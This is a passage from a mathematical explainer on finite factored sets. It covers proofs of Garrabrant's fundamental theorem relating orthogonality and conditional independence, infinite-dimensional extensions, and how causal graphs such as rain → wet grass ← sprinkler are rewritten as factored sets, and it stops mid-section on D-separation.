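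If p divides every Q_(x∩z), we can replace the values of the factors in A with any others that occur in z without changing the value of X. The history of X therefore contains no factor in A.

### Proof of the theorem

Soundness now takes one step. If X ⊥ Y | Z, Lemma 3 gives Q_z · Q_(x∩y∩z) = Q_(x∩z) · Q_(y∩z) for all x, y and z. Evaluating both sides at a product distribution P turns each Q_E into P(E), so

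P(z) · P(x ∩ y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z)

For completeness, suppose that X and Y are independent given Z under every product distribution. Fix x, y and z, and let

q = Q_(x∩z) · Q_(y∩z) − Q_(x∩y∩z) · Q_z

By assumption, q is 0 at every product distribution. We want to show that q is the zero polynomial, because Lemma 3 then gives orthogonality. This does not follow immediately, since a product distribution gives each factor weights that add up to 1. For example, the polynomial x₀ + x₁ − 1 is 0 at every product distribution but is not the zero polynomial.

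Garrabrant gets around this by starting from weights that need not add up to 1. Let f assign any positive number to each part of each factor, and define

P_f(E) = Q_E(f) / Q_S(f)

The polynomial Q_S is the product, over all factors, of the sum of the factor's parts. Dividing by Q_S(f) therefore gives the product distribution in which the probability of each part is its weight divided by the total weight of its factor.

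For example, let f give x₀ the weight 3, y₀ the weight 2, and x₁ and y₁ the weight 1 each. Then Q_S(f) = 4 · 3 = 12, and for the event E that the bits are equal, Q_E(f) = 3 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 7. This gives P_f(E) = 7/12, which matches the earlier table because the weights correspond to the probabilities 3/4 for x₀ and 2/3 for y₀.

Since Q_E(f) = P_f(E) · Q_S(f) for every event E, and each of the two products in q contains two such polynomials, we can take out a common factor:

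q(f) = (P_f(x ∩ z) · P_f(y ∩ z) − P_f(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P_f(z)) · Q_S(f)²

The expression in the large brackets is 0 because X and Y are independent given Z under P_f, so q(f) = 0 for every choice of positive numbers. The same step fails for x₀ + x₁ − 1 because its terms have different degrees, which leaves no common factor to take out.

A polynomial that is 0 whenever all its variables are positive must be the zero polynomial. With one variable, this holds because a nonzero polynomial has only finitely many roots. With more variables, we fix positive values for all of them except one, w. This leaves a polynomial in w that is 0 for every positive w, so all its coefficients are 0. These coefficients are polynomials in the other variables, and they are 0 for all positive values of those variables. Repeating the argument with one variable fewer each time shows that they are zero polynomials.

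Hence q is the zero polynomial. This is true for all x, y and z, so the identity in Lemma 3 holds and X ⊥ Y | Z.

This direction uses only the distributions P_f, which give every element of S positive probability. If X and Y are independent given Z under all of these, they are orthogonal given Z, so by soundness they are also independent given Z under the product distributions that include zeros. Mayer considers only distributions that assign probability zero to the same events as a fixed reference distribution, and he similarly notes that allowing additional events of probability zero does not change the result.

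### Checking the OR event by hand

Let z be the event {01, 10, 11}, that at least one of two bits X and Y is 1. The histories of X and Y given z are both {X, Y}, so by the theorem the bits are dependent given z under some product distribution. This happens exactly when each bit has a positive probability of being 0 and a positive probability of being 1.

The table gives both sides of the identity in Lemma 3, and their difference, for all four combinations of values. In the first row, one side is 0 because 00 is not in z.

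| Values | Q_(x∩z) · Q_(y∩z) | Q_(x∩y∩z) · Q_z | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀, y₀ | x₀y₁ · x₁y₀ | 0 | x₀x₁y₀y₁ |
| x₀, y₁ | x₀y₁ · (x₀ + x₁)y₁ | x₀y₁ · (x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁) | −x₀x₁y₀y₁ |
| x₁, y₀ | x₁(y₀ + y₁) · x₁y₀ | x₁y₀ · (x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁) | −x₀x₁y₀y₁ |
| x₁, y₁ | x₁(y₀ + y₁) · (x₀ + x₁)y₁ | x₁y₁ · (x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁) | x₀x₁y₀y₁ |

For fair bits, x₀x₁y₀y₁ is 1/16. In the first row, for example, P(x₀ ∩ z) · P(y₀ ∩ z) = 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16, while P(x₀ ∩ y₀ ∩ z) · P(z) = 0 · 3/4 = 0. The difference is 0 only if one of the four parts has probability zero, which means at least one of the bits is certain.

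Divisibility fails too. Q_z is irreducible and has three terms, but the product in the first row is a monomial, and every divisor of a monomial has only one term.

If z is {00, 11} instead, the first row becomes x₀y₀ · x₀y₀ on one side and x₀y₀ · (x₀y₀ + x₁y₁) on the other. The two sides again differ by x₀x₁y₀y₁. For fair bits they equal 1/16 and 1/8, the same numbers as in the first example of conditioning destroying independence.

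In both cases, the difference in every row of the calculation is zero only when a bit is certain. For other events and variables, a difference that is not identically zero can also be zero at distributions that give every outcome positive probability. For example, the difference is zero for two fair coins when we compare the first bit with whether the bits are equal.

### A proof without characteristic polynomials

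Garrabrant and colleagues give another proof of the theorem, which they credit to Mayer and describe as more elegant. They first prove the theorem for events T and R given an event E, then extend it to variables. The history of a variable is the union of the histories of its values.

In the soundness proof, C is the history of T given E. Each of the events T ∩ E, R ∩ E, T ∩ R ∩ E and E is the product of a set of combinations for the factors in C and a set of combinations for the other factors. The probability of each event is then the product of the probabilities of its two sets, so both sides of the independence equation are products of the same four numbers. This is the table of factorizations from Lemma 3 with probabilities in place of polynomials.

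To prove completeness, they call a factor relevant to T given E if changing its distribution, with the other factors' distributions held fixed, can change P(T | E). They prove that the history of T given E contains exactly the relevant factors. They also prove that if T and R are independent given E under every product distribution, no factor is relevant to both, so the histories of T and R given E are disjoint.

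A short calculation explains why a factor b can't be relevant to both. If we fix the distributions of the other factors, the probabilities of T ∩ E, R ∩ E, T ∩ R ∩ E and E are each a weighted sum of the probabilities of the parts of b. Independence under every choice of those probabilities means that the sum for T ∩ E times the sum for R ∩ E equals the sum for T ∩ R ∩ E times the sum for E, as polynomials. If E is possible, its sum is a polynomial of degree 1 and therefore irreducible, so it divides the sum for T ∩ E or the sum for R ∩ E. One of these is then a constant multiple of the sum for E, which makes P(T | E) or P(R | E) the same for every distribution of b. (Which of the two stays the same can't depend on the distributions of the other factors. If b were relevant to T for some of them and to R for others, two nonzero polynomials would have a product equal to zero.)

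Relevance also explains more directly the "artificial history" that a reader of the forum post asked about. Given that at least one of two bits is 1, the first bit is 1 with probability x₁ / (1 − x₀y₀). This probability is 2/3 for fair bits, and 4/7 if we bias only the second bit so that it is 0 with probability 1/4. The second factor is in the history of the first bit given this event because it affects the first bit's probability, even though we can read off the first bit without it.

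Given that the first two of three bits are equal, the first bit is 0 with probability

a₀c₀(d₀ + d₁) / ((a₀c₀ + a₁c₁)(d₀ + d₁)) = a₀c₀ / (a₀c₀ + a₁c₁)

The polynomial for the block {B₃} cancels, so the third bit's distribution makes no difference, but the second bit's does. The history is {B₁, B₂}.

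## What the theorem says about a single distribution, and why the set must be finite

The fundamental theorem concerns all the product distributions on a factored set, but an observer usually has data from only one. Orthogonal variables are independent under that distribution, but variables that are not orthogonal may happen to be independent under it too.

### Accidental independence

In the two-bit set with basis {X, Y}, let p and q be the probabilities that the first and the second bit are 1. The bits are equal with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so

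P(x₁ ∩ v₀) − P(x₁) · P(v₀) = pq − p(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The other three combinations of values give the same difference or its negative. X and V are therefore independent exactly when q = 1/2, p = 0 or p = 1. They are never orthogonal, because the history of V is {X, Y} whatever the probabilities are.

| p | q | P(x₁ ∩ v₀) | P(v₀) | P(x₁) · P(v₀) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
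| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.138 | 0.042 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.153 | 0.496 | 0.1488 | 0.0042 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the third row, the second bit is fair. In the last row, the first bit is constant and therefore independent of everything. We call an independence accidental if it holds under the given distribution even though the variables are not orthogonal.

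We can list every accident on the two-bit set when p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1. If a variable has only one value on a part z, its history given z is empty, so its independence given z is not an accident. If both variables take several values on z, they can be independent given z only if every value of one occurs with every value of the other. That needs at least four elements, so z must be the whole set, and the two variables must split it into pairs in different ways. Only X, Y and V split the set into pairs. X and Y are orthogonal, so the only accidents are the independence of X and V when q = 1/2 and of Y and V when p = 1/2.

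If we draw each pair (p, q) as a point in a square, the distributions with accidents are the four sides and the two lines that cross in the middle. Together they have zero area. The point (0.3, 0.6) lies on none of these lines, so that distribution has exactly the independences that the factored set implies.

### Almost every product distribution has no accidents

The same holds for every finite factored set. Suppose that X and Y are not orthogonal given Z. By Lemma 3, there are parts x, y and z for which

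Q_(x∩z) · Q_(y∩z) − Q_(x∩y∩z) · Q_z

is not the zero polynomial. Any product distribution that makes X and Y independent given Z is a root of this polynomial. For the first bit and V, with the parts x₁ and v₀, the polynomial is x₀x₁(y₀ + y₁)(y₀ − y₁).

The weights of each factor's parts add up to 1, so we can replace one weight per factor by 1 minus the others. In the example, this gives p(1 − p)(1 − 2q). The replacement never produces the zero polynomial, since we saw in the proof of the theorem that a difference of this form is the zero polynomial if it is 0 at every product distribution.

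The set of roots of a nonzero polynomial has zero volume. A nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots. When there are more variables, fixing all but one leaves a polynomial in the remaining variable, whose coefficients depend on the fixed values. This polynomial has finitely many roots unless all its coefficients are 0. By the same argument with one variable fewer, that happens only for a set of fixed values with zero volume.

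Each failed orthogonality therefore excludes only a set of distributions with zero volume. The two-bit set has 15³ = 3,375 triples of partitions and the three-bit set has about 71 billion, but any finite set has finitely many, and a finite union of zero-volume sets has zero volume. So almost every product distribution has exactly the independences that F implies. The theorem alone guarantees only that, for each failed orthogonality, the independence fails in some distribution, possibly a different one each time. This argument shows that a single distribution works for all of them.

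"Almost every" refers to the distributions that F allows. The trivial factorization {D} allows every distribution on the four strings, and those that make the two bits independent form a surface with zero volume. Independence is therefore a coincidence under {D}, whereas {X, Y} guarantees it. This is a reason to prefer {X, Y} even though {D} fits any data.

### From an independence to an order in time

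Suppose we observe two-bit strings and find that X and V are independent and that V takes both values. If the independence is not an accident, X and V are orthogonal in the factored set behind the data. Then h(X) is a strict subset of h(Y), by the earlier argument from the union rule. That argument also works in Garrabrant's larger models, where several hidden elements can represent the same string, because X, Y and V become partitions of the hidden set and each is still a function of the other two. The first bit therefore comes strictly before the second in every model, however many hidden factors it has.

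### Faithfulness and exact symmetry

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data make a similar assumption. They assume that the distribution is faithful to the graph, meaning that the only independences among the nodes are those that d-separation implies. Mayer describes classical causal discovery as a search for graphs whose d-separations match the independences in the data exactly.

Faithfulness fails when two influences cancel. If exercise lowers weight directly but also raises it by increasing appetite, the two effects could balance, leaving exercise and weight independent although an arrow joins them. The volume argument also works for graphs whose variables have finitely many values, where the free numbers are the probabilities of each node given its parents, so almost every distribution that fits such a graph is faithful to it.

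Factored sets require more, because there must be no accidents among any of the partitions. Two fair coins are faithful to the graph with nodes X and Y and no arrows, since the only independence between the nodes is the one the graph implies. But under the basis {X, Y}, the same coins have accidents involving V, which is not a node.

One objection to the volume argument is that exact symmetries do occur. The argument would be decisive if p and q were drawn at random from a continuous range, but a coin is fair because its two sides are nearly alike. People also build exact symmetries on purpose. In a one-time pad, a sender combines each message bit X with a secret random key bit Y and transmits a bit V that indicates whether the two are equal. With p = 0.3 and q = 1/2, V is independent of X, which is why the cipher is secure. Somebody who took this independence for orthogonality would conclude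 that the message and the transmitted bit both come before the key, although the sender needs the key to compute the transmitted bit.

X is also independent of Y. By composition, the two independences cannot both be orthogonalities, as with the fair coins, so at least one is accidental. We can't tell which from the data, because choosing a message bit and a fair V independently, and computing Y from them, gives the same four probabilities.

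Distributions close to an accidental independence also cause trouble, and unlike exact accidents they have positive volume. If the second bit is 1 with probability 0.51, the first bit changes the chance that the bits are equal by only 0.02. With a fair first bit and 2,500 observations, the standard error of the estimated gap is also 0.02. So even when there are no exact accidents, an observer may fail to detect a dependence that exists.

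### Where finiteness enters

A factored set can be infinite because it has infinitely many factors or because some factor has infinitely many parts. Garrabrant calls a factored set with finitely many factors finite-dimensional, even if S is infinite.

Histories exist as long as there are finitely many factors, because there are then only finitely many generating sets to intersect. The proof of the fundamental theorem also needs S itself to be finite, because otherwise the characteristic polynomials would be infinite sums.

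The "almost every" argument also needs a finite S, because an infinite set has infinitely many triples of partitions. Suppose the only factor is a real number with a continuous distribution, and divide the line into four intervals of probability 1/4. The event that the number is in the first or second interval is independent of the event that it is in the first or third. This independence is accidental, since both events depend on the same factor. Every continuous distribution has accidental independences like this, though the intervals differ between distributions.

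### Two examples with infinitely many factors

Let S be the set of all subsets of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., with one factor for each number n, recording whether n is in the subset. Each element is in effect an infinite string of bits. Garrabrant uses this factored set in two examples.

In one infinite example, the elements are sets of natural numbers, each factor records whether a particular number is included, and T is the partition by whether the set is finite or infinite. Adding or removing a single number never changes whether a set is finite, so the factors still generate T after any one of them is removed, and no factor is in every generating set. If we define the history as the intersection of all generating sets, T has an empty history and is orthogonal to itself, although it has two parts.

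Garrabrant suggests that this may be a feature. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, the subset is finite with probability 0 or 1 under every product distribution, so T is independent of itself under each of them. If each number is included with probability 1/2, the subset is almost surely infinite. If n is included with probability 1/2ⁿ, the subset's expected size is 2 and it is almost surely finite.

Garrabrant considers two other definitions. One calls two partitions orthogonal if disjoint sets of factors generate them. The other merges the factors into finitely many larger ones and then uses ordinary histories. Both make T entangled with itself. A set of factors generates T only if it omits at most finitely many factors, and two such sets always overlap. After merging, at least one of the larger factors contains infinitely many of the original ones, and T depends on it. Garrabrant is most optimistic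 about merging, because he conjectures that it can satisfy the compositional semigraphoid axioms, which he thinks the other definitions cannot. But the fundamental theorem then fails for T, which is independent of itself under every product distribution but not orthogonal to itself.

His other example has two variables, whether the subset is empty and whether it contains every number. Both depend on all the factors, so they should count as entangled. Let pₙ be the probability that n is in the subset. The empty set has probability (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is positive only if pₙ tends to 0. The full set has probability p₀p₁p₂…, which is positive only if pₙ tends to 1. Since pₙ cannot tend to both, at least one of these probabilities is zero, so the variables are independent under every product distribution.

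With finitely many fair bits, the two variables are dependent, but the dependence weakens as the number of bits grows. The bits cannot be all 0s and all 1s at once, so the joint probability is 0, while the product of the two probabilities is 1/16 for two bits and about one in a million for ten. With infinitely many bits, the dependence disappears and completeness fails.

### Finitely many infinite factors

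Garrabrant conjectures that the fundamental theorem holds for all finite-dimensional factored sets, but he does not specify which distributions he means. If they include those that put all their weight on finitely many elements, and independence is defined by the product formula, the conjecture follows from the finite theorem.

The soundness proof works as before, because the probabilities of the four events still factor into the same four numbers. To prove completeness, suppose that X and Y are not orthogonal given a part z.

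1. There are finitely many sets C of factors. For each C that fails to generate X|z, pick two elements of z that show the failure, and do the same for Y|z.
2. Add elements, if necessary, so that the chosen elements take at least two values on each factor. Let S′ be the set of all elements that we can assemble from the factor values of the chosen ones. S′ is finite, and the factors of S are also factors of S′.
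3. On S′, the same sets C generate X and Y inside z as before, so the two histories are the same and still overlap.
4. The finite theorem gives a product distribution on S′ under which X and Y are dependent given Z. We extend it to S by giving all other elements probability zero.

With infinitely many factors, this argument fails at the first step, since there are infinitely many sets C.

*Countably Factored Spaces*, a forum post that followed Garrabrant's series, reports that Filan extended all the results, including the fundamental theorem, to countable sets with help from a user called TurnTrout. In this setting, polynomials become power series with infinitely many terms, each with finitely many variables. A countable set cannot have infinitely many factors, because even factors with two parts each would give as many elements as there are infinite bit strings.

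### Countably many factors

*Countably Factored Spaces* allows countably many factors but restricts the partitions. S must be a compact metrizable space, meaning that it has a distance under which every sequence has a subsequence converging to a point of S. The set of infinite bit strings is an example. The post allows a partition only if any two of its parts lie in disjoint open sets made up of whole parts, and it conditions only on closed events. Every part of an allowed partition is therefore closed, so a sequence inside it cannot converge to a point outside.

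The partition T shows why this helps. For each n, the factors for the numbers from n upwards generate T. If we take their values from the empty set and all other values from the full set, we get {0, 1, …, n − 1}, which is finite, like the empty set. As n grows, these subsets converge to the full set, which is infinite. The intersection of the generating sets is empty, and the empty set of factors does not generate T. If the parts were closed, the limit would stay in the same part, and the intersection would still generate the partition. Histories therefore exist for the admitted partitions, and the post shows that the semigraphoid axioms carry over.

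The restriction excludes both of Garrabrant's examples. Whether a subset is empty is not an admissible question, because the nonempty sets {0}, {1}, {2} and so on converge to the empty set. On infinite bit strings, a yes-or-no question is admissible only if its answer depends on finitely many bits.

The post proves that orthogonality implies independence in the product form. It describes the converse as fairly plausible but leaves it open, because the analogue of a characteristic polynomial would be an uncountable sum of products of countably many variables. It also leaves open a version with conditional probabilities. That version matters when every part of Z has probability zero, as when Z is a continuous measurement, because the product form then reduces to 0 = 0.

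### Relative to a reference distribution

Mayer proves both directions of the theorem with conditional probabilities. The result covers any number of factors of any size, but it is relative to a reference distribution under which the factors are independent. X and Y have almost surely disjoint histories if and only if they are independent given Z under every product distribution with the same probability-zero events as the reference. Here a history can vary with the value of Z, and changing it on an event of probability zero makes no difference.

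In the finite case, a reference that gives every element positive probability covers all product distributions that also do so. With infinitely many factors, no reference covers such a broad class. In an infinite sequence of fair coin flips, the proportion of heads tends to 1/2 with probability 1. If each coin instead lands heads with probability 0.51, the proportion tends to 1/2 with probability 0, so the two distributions need different references.

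Mayer also shows that the rectangle condition is no longer enough. In a special case of his counterexample, each of two factors is a number between 0 and 1 with a label, 1 or 2. Z groups elements in fours, and two numbers a and b determine each group. The first factor is a with label 1 or a + b/4 with label 2, and the second is b with label 1 or b + a/4 with label 2. Every other element forms a part of its own. Each group is a two-by-two rectangle, so the rectangle condition holds in every part.

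Now let both factors be uniformly distributed. As a and b range over a small square, three of the four combinations sweep out the same area as the square, and the combination with both labels 2 sweeps out 15/16 of that area. Given Z, the four elements therefore have probabilities 16/63, 16/63, 16/63 and 15/63. Each label is 1 with probability 32/63, so independence would make both labels 1 with probability 1,024/3,969. The actual probability is 16/63, or 1,008/3,969, so the factors are dependent given Z, although every part is a rectangle.

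Mayer therefore replaces the rectangle condition with the independence it was meant to guarantee. He requires a set of factors to be independent of the remaining factors given Z under the reference distribution, and proves that this independence then holds under every other distribution the theorem covers.

With this definition, the partition T has an empty history for every reference, because its value is certain under each one. The history of the question of whether the subset is full depends on the reference. If each number is in the subset with probability 1/2, the answer is almost surely no, and the history is empty. If each number n is in the subset with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, the full set has probability about 0.29, and the history contains every factor.

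## Causal graphs rewritten as factored sets

We can rewrite any causal graph as a finite factored set if it has finitely many nodes and each node has finitely many values. Each factor represents how one node's value depends on its parents' values. The nodes themselves can't be the factors, because factors are independent under every product distribution and a node usually depends on its parents.

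The example in this section is the graph rain → wet grass ← sprinkler. Each node is either 0 (no) or 1 (yes).

### One factor for each node

Pearl writes each node as a function of its parents and a noise term, and the noise terms of different nodes are independent. Each value of the noise determines a function from the parents' values to the node's values, which we call a response. We give each node one factor, with one part for each possible response.

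Rain and the sprinkler have no parents, so their responses are their values, and each has a factor of size 2. The parents of the wet grass have four combinations of values, and the grass can be wet or dry for each, so it has 2⁴ = 16 responses. We write a response as four digits, using 1 for wet and 0 for dry, which give the state of the grass with neither parent, with the sprinkler only, with rain only, and with both. For example, 0111 means that the grass is wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and 0000 means that it is always dry.

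The set consists of all triples of a value for rain, a value for the sprinkler and a response, so it has 2 · 2 · 16 = 64 elements and three factors. The nodes are partitions of this set. In the element (1, 0, 0111), it rains, the sprinkler is off, and the grass is wet because the third digit of the response is 1.

A factored set with only the eight outcomes of the three nodes as its elements would not have matched the graph. A distribution that fits the graph has six free numbers: the probability of rain, the probability of the sprinkler, and the probability of wet grass for each of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler. A factorization of eight elements can have one factor of size 8, two factors of sizes 2 and 4, or three factors of size 2, and its product distributions then have seven, four or three free numbers.

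Rain and the sprinkler are factors, so each is its own history. The wetness of the grass depends on all three factors. With the response 0111, changing the rain changes the wetness when the sprinkler is off, and changing the sprinkler changes it when there is no rain. Changing the response from 0000 to 1111 always changes the wetness.

| Node | No condition | Given wet grass | Given dry grass |
|---|---|---|---|
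| Rain | {rain} | {rain, sprinkler, response} | {rain, sprinkler, response} |
| Sprinkler | {sprinkler} | {rain, sprinkler, response} | {rain, sprinkler, response} |
| Wet grass | {rain, sprinkler, response} | {} | {} |

Rain and the sprinkler are orthogonal, but they are entangled given wet grass. The grass is wet in both (1, 0, 0111) and (0, 1, 0111). If we take the rain from the second and everything else from the first, we get (0, 0, 0111), where the grass is dry. So the rain factor does not satisfy the rectangle condition.

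Counting shows that no other split works either. The grass is wet in 32 elements, so the counts for the two sides of a split must multiply to 32. Among these elements, rain takes 2 values and the other two factors take 24 combinations, which gives 48. The same holds for the sprinkler. The response takes 15 values, every one except 0000, and the other two factors take 4 combinations, which gives 60. All three factors therefore form one block, and by symmetry the same is true when the grass is dry.

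### Ancestors have smaller histories

In any graph, the history of a node consists of its own factor and the factors of its ancestors. These factors determine the node's value, because we can work out the values one by one, starting from the nodes without parents. All of them are needed. If u is an ancestor of v, we can choose responses that make each node after u on a directed path from u to v copy the one before it. Changing only the response of u from "always 0" to "always 1" then changes v.

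A node u is therefore an ancestor of another node v exactly when h(u) is a strict subset of h(v), which Garrabrant and colleagues also prove. In one sentence, Mayer reverses the direction, so that h(X) ⊆ h(Y) corresponds to Y being an ancestor of X. The example supports the first direction, since {rain} is a subset of {rain, sprinkler, response} and rain is the ancestor.

The histories also show that two nodes are orthogonal without conditioning on anything when neither is an ancestor of the other and they have no common ancestor.

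### Why conditional orthogonality matches d-separation

d-separation and conditional orthogonality each hold exactly when the independence holds throughout a class of distributions, namely those that fit the graph and the product distributions on the factored set. So we only need to show that the product distributions produce exactly the node distributions that fit the graph.

It rains, the sprinkler is off and the grass is wet exactly when the rain factor is 1, the sprinkler factor is 0 and the third digit of the response is 1. These conditions concern three different factors, so under any product distribution on the 64 elements, the probability of the outcome is the product of their probabilities. The response is independent of rain and the sprinkler, so the probability that its third digit is 1 equals the probability of wet grass given rain and no sprinkler. This gives the graph's product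 formula for this outcome.

Conversely, suppose a distribution fits the graph, and the grass is wet with probability 0.1 with neither parent, 0.7 with the sprinkler only, 0.8 with rain only and 0.9 with both. We give each response the product of the probabilities of its four digits, so 0111 gets 0.9 · 0.7 · 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.4536. The responses whose third digit is 1 then have a total probability of 0.8, matching the probability of wet grass with rain only, and the same holds for the other digits. If a combination of parent values has probability zero, we can choose any probabilities for its digit.

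The same argument works for every graph, so orthogonality given a set of nodes coincides with d-separation. If rain has probability 0.2 and the sprinkler 0.5, then with the probabilities above the grass is wet with probability 0.49. Given wet grass, the probability of rain is 0.17/0.49, or about 0.35. If we also learn that the sprinkler was on, it falls to 0.09/0.37, or about 0.24. Rain and the sprinkler are therefore entangled given wet grass.

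### One factor for each combination of parents' values

Garrabrant and colleagues use a finer construction, which gives a node one factor for each combination of its parents' values. The four digits of the response become four separate factors, so the wet-grass graph has six factors of size 2 and the same 64 elements. The history of the wet grass contains all six factors. Rain and the sprinkler are again orthogonal, but not after conditioning on wet grass, because all six factors then form one block. The proof that orthogonality matches d-separation also compares the distributions on the graph and on the factored set.

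Both constructions produce the same node distributions, so by the fundamental theorem they give the same conditional orthogonality relations among functions of the nodes. They can differ on other variables. For example, whether rain alone would make the grass wet and whether the sprinkler alone would do so are two digits of the response. These two variables are orthogonal in the construction with six factors but not in the one with three.

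The finer construction therefore assumes more. If somebody sometimes covers the lawn with a tarpaulin, neither rain nor the sprinkler can wet the grass on those days, so the two digits are dependent. The construction with three factors allows this dependence, but the one with six does not. We can't tell which construction is right by observing the nodes, because on any day we see only the digit for the values that rain and the sprinkler actually have.

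The product distributions have 17 free parameters with three factors and six with six factors. The distributions that fit the graph also have six, and Garrabrant and colleagues state that their product distributions correspond one-to-one to these. The one-to-one correspondence requires every combination of parents' values to have positive probability. If it always rains, the digits for days without rain don't affect the nodes, so many product distributions give the same distribution over the nodes. This doesn't affect the match with d-separation, which only requires every fitting distribution to arise at least once.

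### Independences that d-separation does not cover

The set of eight joint outcomes of the three nodes has 4,140 partitions. d-separation relates only nodes and sets of nodes, while conditional orthogonality applies to all of these partitions and to variables that are not functions of the nodes, such as the digits of the response.

In the chain rain → grass → mud, rain affects whether the grass is dry, damp or soaked, and the grass affects whether somebody's shoes get muddy. Rain has 2 values, the grass has 3² = 9 possible responses to rain, and mud has 2³ = 8 possible responses to the grass, so the factored set has 2 × 9 × 8 = 144 elements. Whether the grass is soaked is a function of the grass node's value alone.

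| Condition | History of rain | History of mud |
|---|---|---|
| Soaked | {rain, grass response} | {mud response} |
| Not soaked | {rain, grass response} | {rain, grass response, mud response} |

If the grass is soaked, mud depends only on how the shoes respond to soaked grass, so it is orthogonal to rain. If the grass is not soaked, it can be dry or damp, and rain still affects which, so mud is not orthogonal to rain. If we add whether the grass is soaked to the graph as a new node with an arrow from grass, d-separation does not imply that rain and mud are independent given that node, because it does not treat the node's two values separately.

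When we condition on the nodes themselves in a factored set that includes every response, an orthogonality between other nodes that holds given one value of a node holds given all its values. This is because renaming the node's values, and adjusting the responses to match, maps the set and its factors onto themselves, so all the values behave alike.

Leaving out some responses removes this symmetry. Suppose rain has no effect on the grass when an awning is closed over the lawn. In the graph awning → wet grass ← rain, the two digits for a closed awning must then be equal, so only 8 of the 16 responses remain and the set has 2 · 2 · 8 = 32 elements. Given a closed awning, the history of the wet grass is {response}, and the grass is orthogonal to rain. Given an open awning, the history also contains rain. The graph has an arrow from rain to wet grass, so the two are never d-separated. Likewise,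 the lamp that shows one of two bits depending on a switch is independent of whichever bit the switch does not select.

### Arrows and interventions

Garrabrant told Filan that a factored set drawn as a graph would be "a bunch of nodes that are not connected at all". One could add arrows from the factors to the variables computed from them, but no arrow would join two factors.

If we know which partitions are the nodes of a graph, we can recover its arrows from the factored set. Mayer points out that the d-separations determine which nodes an arrow joins, and the ancestor relation then determines its direction. For example, the histories of A, B and C are nested in the same order in A → B → C and in the same graph with an extra arrow A → C, but A and C are orthogonal given B only in the first graph. But the 64-element set doesn't specify which of its partitions are rain, sprinkler and wet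 grass, so we have to supply that information separately.

A graph also comes with a standard rule for interventions. To predict the effect of setting a node to a given value, we delete the arrows into that node, fix its value, and let all other nodes depend on their parents as before. In the example, observing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to about 0.35, but wetting the grass with a hose leaves it at 0.2 because we delete the arrow from rain to wet grass.

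Garrabrant suggests that the chimera function could play this role, since χ_C(s, t) starts from t and changes only the factors in C to their values in s. This works directly for rain, because we can change its factor and leave the others alone. For other variables it may be unclear which factors to change. He calls a partition counterfactable if it equals the common refinement of its history, so that its value fixes every factor in the history. Wet grass has two parts, but the common refinement of its history has 64, so it is not counterfactable. We could make the grass wet by changing the rain, the sprinkler or the response, and the results would differ.

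Garrabrant also defines a weaker, relative version, in which X is counterfactable relative to T if the common refinement of h(X) is orthogonal to T given X. Suppose we add a node for muddy shoes, with an arrow from wet grass. Given whether the grass is wet, mud's history contains only its own response. The other three factors describe how the grass came to be wet or dry, which someone who cares only about their shoes can ignore. Wet grass is therefore counterfactable relative to mud, but not relative to rain.

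We can also copy the graph's rule by setting the grass's response to 1111 and leaving rain and the sprinkler unchanged. This relies on knowing from the graph that the factor belongs to the wet grass.

### How the set grows

The graph is also much smaller than the factored set. For a node with two values and k two-valued parents, the graph needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. In the factored set, the node has one response for each way of assigning 0 or 1 to these combinations, so it has 2 to the power 2ᵏ responses.

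| Parents | Combinations of their values | All responses | Smaller list of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 17 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 33 |

With one factor for each combination, we could describe the last node by 32 factors of size 2, but the set would still have billions of elements. A computer can check d-separation in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows, but applying the definition of conditional orthogonality directly requires going through the elements.

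The last column gives a shorter list that preserves the orthogonalities among functions of the nodes. For the wet grass it contains 0000, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, which reduces the set from 64 elements to 20. Product distributions on the smaller set produce only some of the distributions that fit the graph, those in which the four probabilities of wet grass add up to at most 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an independence holds for some product distribution and all others sufficiently close to it, the variables are orthogonal. The 20-element set covers such a region of distributions, so it has the same orthogonalities among these functions as the full set. But it lacks the response 1111, so we can't use it to imitate the hose.

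### Deterministic nodes in a graph

Garrabrant and colleagues write that d-separation is undefined for variables that are deterministic functions of other variables. This is true when the function is not a node in the graph. If we add it as a node, d-separation applies to it, and all the independences that d-separation implies are correct, but it can miss others.

A deterministic node does not cause a problem by itself. Suppose the grass is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on. The graph rain → wet grass ← sprinkler fits, where wet grass has probability 0 or 1 given the other two nodes. If rain and the sprinkler are both uncertain, the only independence between separate nodes or groups of nodes is between rain and the sprinkler, and d-separation finds it.

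Suppose we add muddy shoes, which depend on the wet grass and on chance, to the graph. Rain and the sprinkler together determine whether the grass is wet, so wet grass and mud are independent given rain and the sprinkler. d-separation misses this independence because an arrow joins wet grass and mud.

No other graph on the four nodes has exactly the right d-separations either. The variables follow the same pattern as the gas and its thermometer, with wet grass as the temperature and mud as the reading. D-separation can't produce this pattern because, unlike orthogonality, it satisfies the intersection axiom.

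A factored set with factors for rain, the sprinkler and the response of the shoes has 2 · 2 · 4 = 16 elements and represents all of these relations. The wet grass has no factor of its own, and its history is {rain, sprinkler}.

To prove formally that factored sets are more expressive, Garrabrant and colleagues use a smaller example with two variables, a number that can be 0, 1 or 2 and whether that number is positive. Whether the number is positive is independent of itself given the number, but no graph d-separates a node from itself given a different node. Somebody who uses d-separation only for disjoint sets of nodes could reject this example, but that objection does not apply to the muddy shoes.

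### D-separation

In 1990, Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl extended d-separation to graphs in which some nodes are marked as deterministic, meaning that they are functions of their parents. Their rule, D-separation with a capital D, has two steps:

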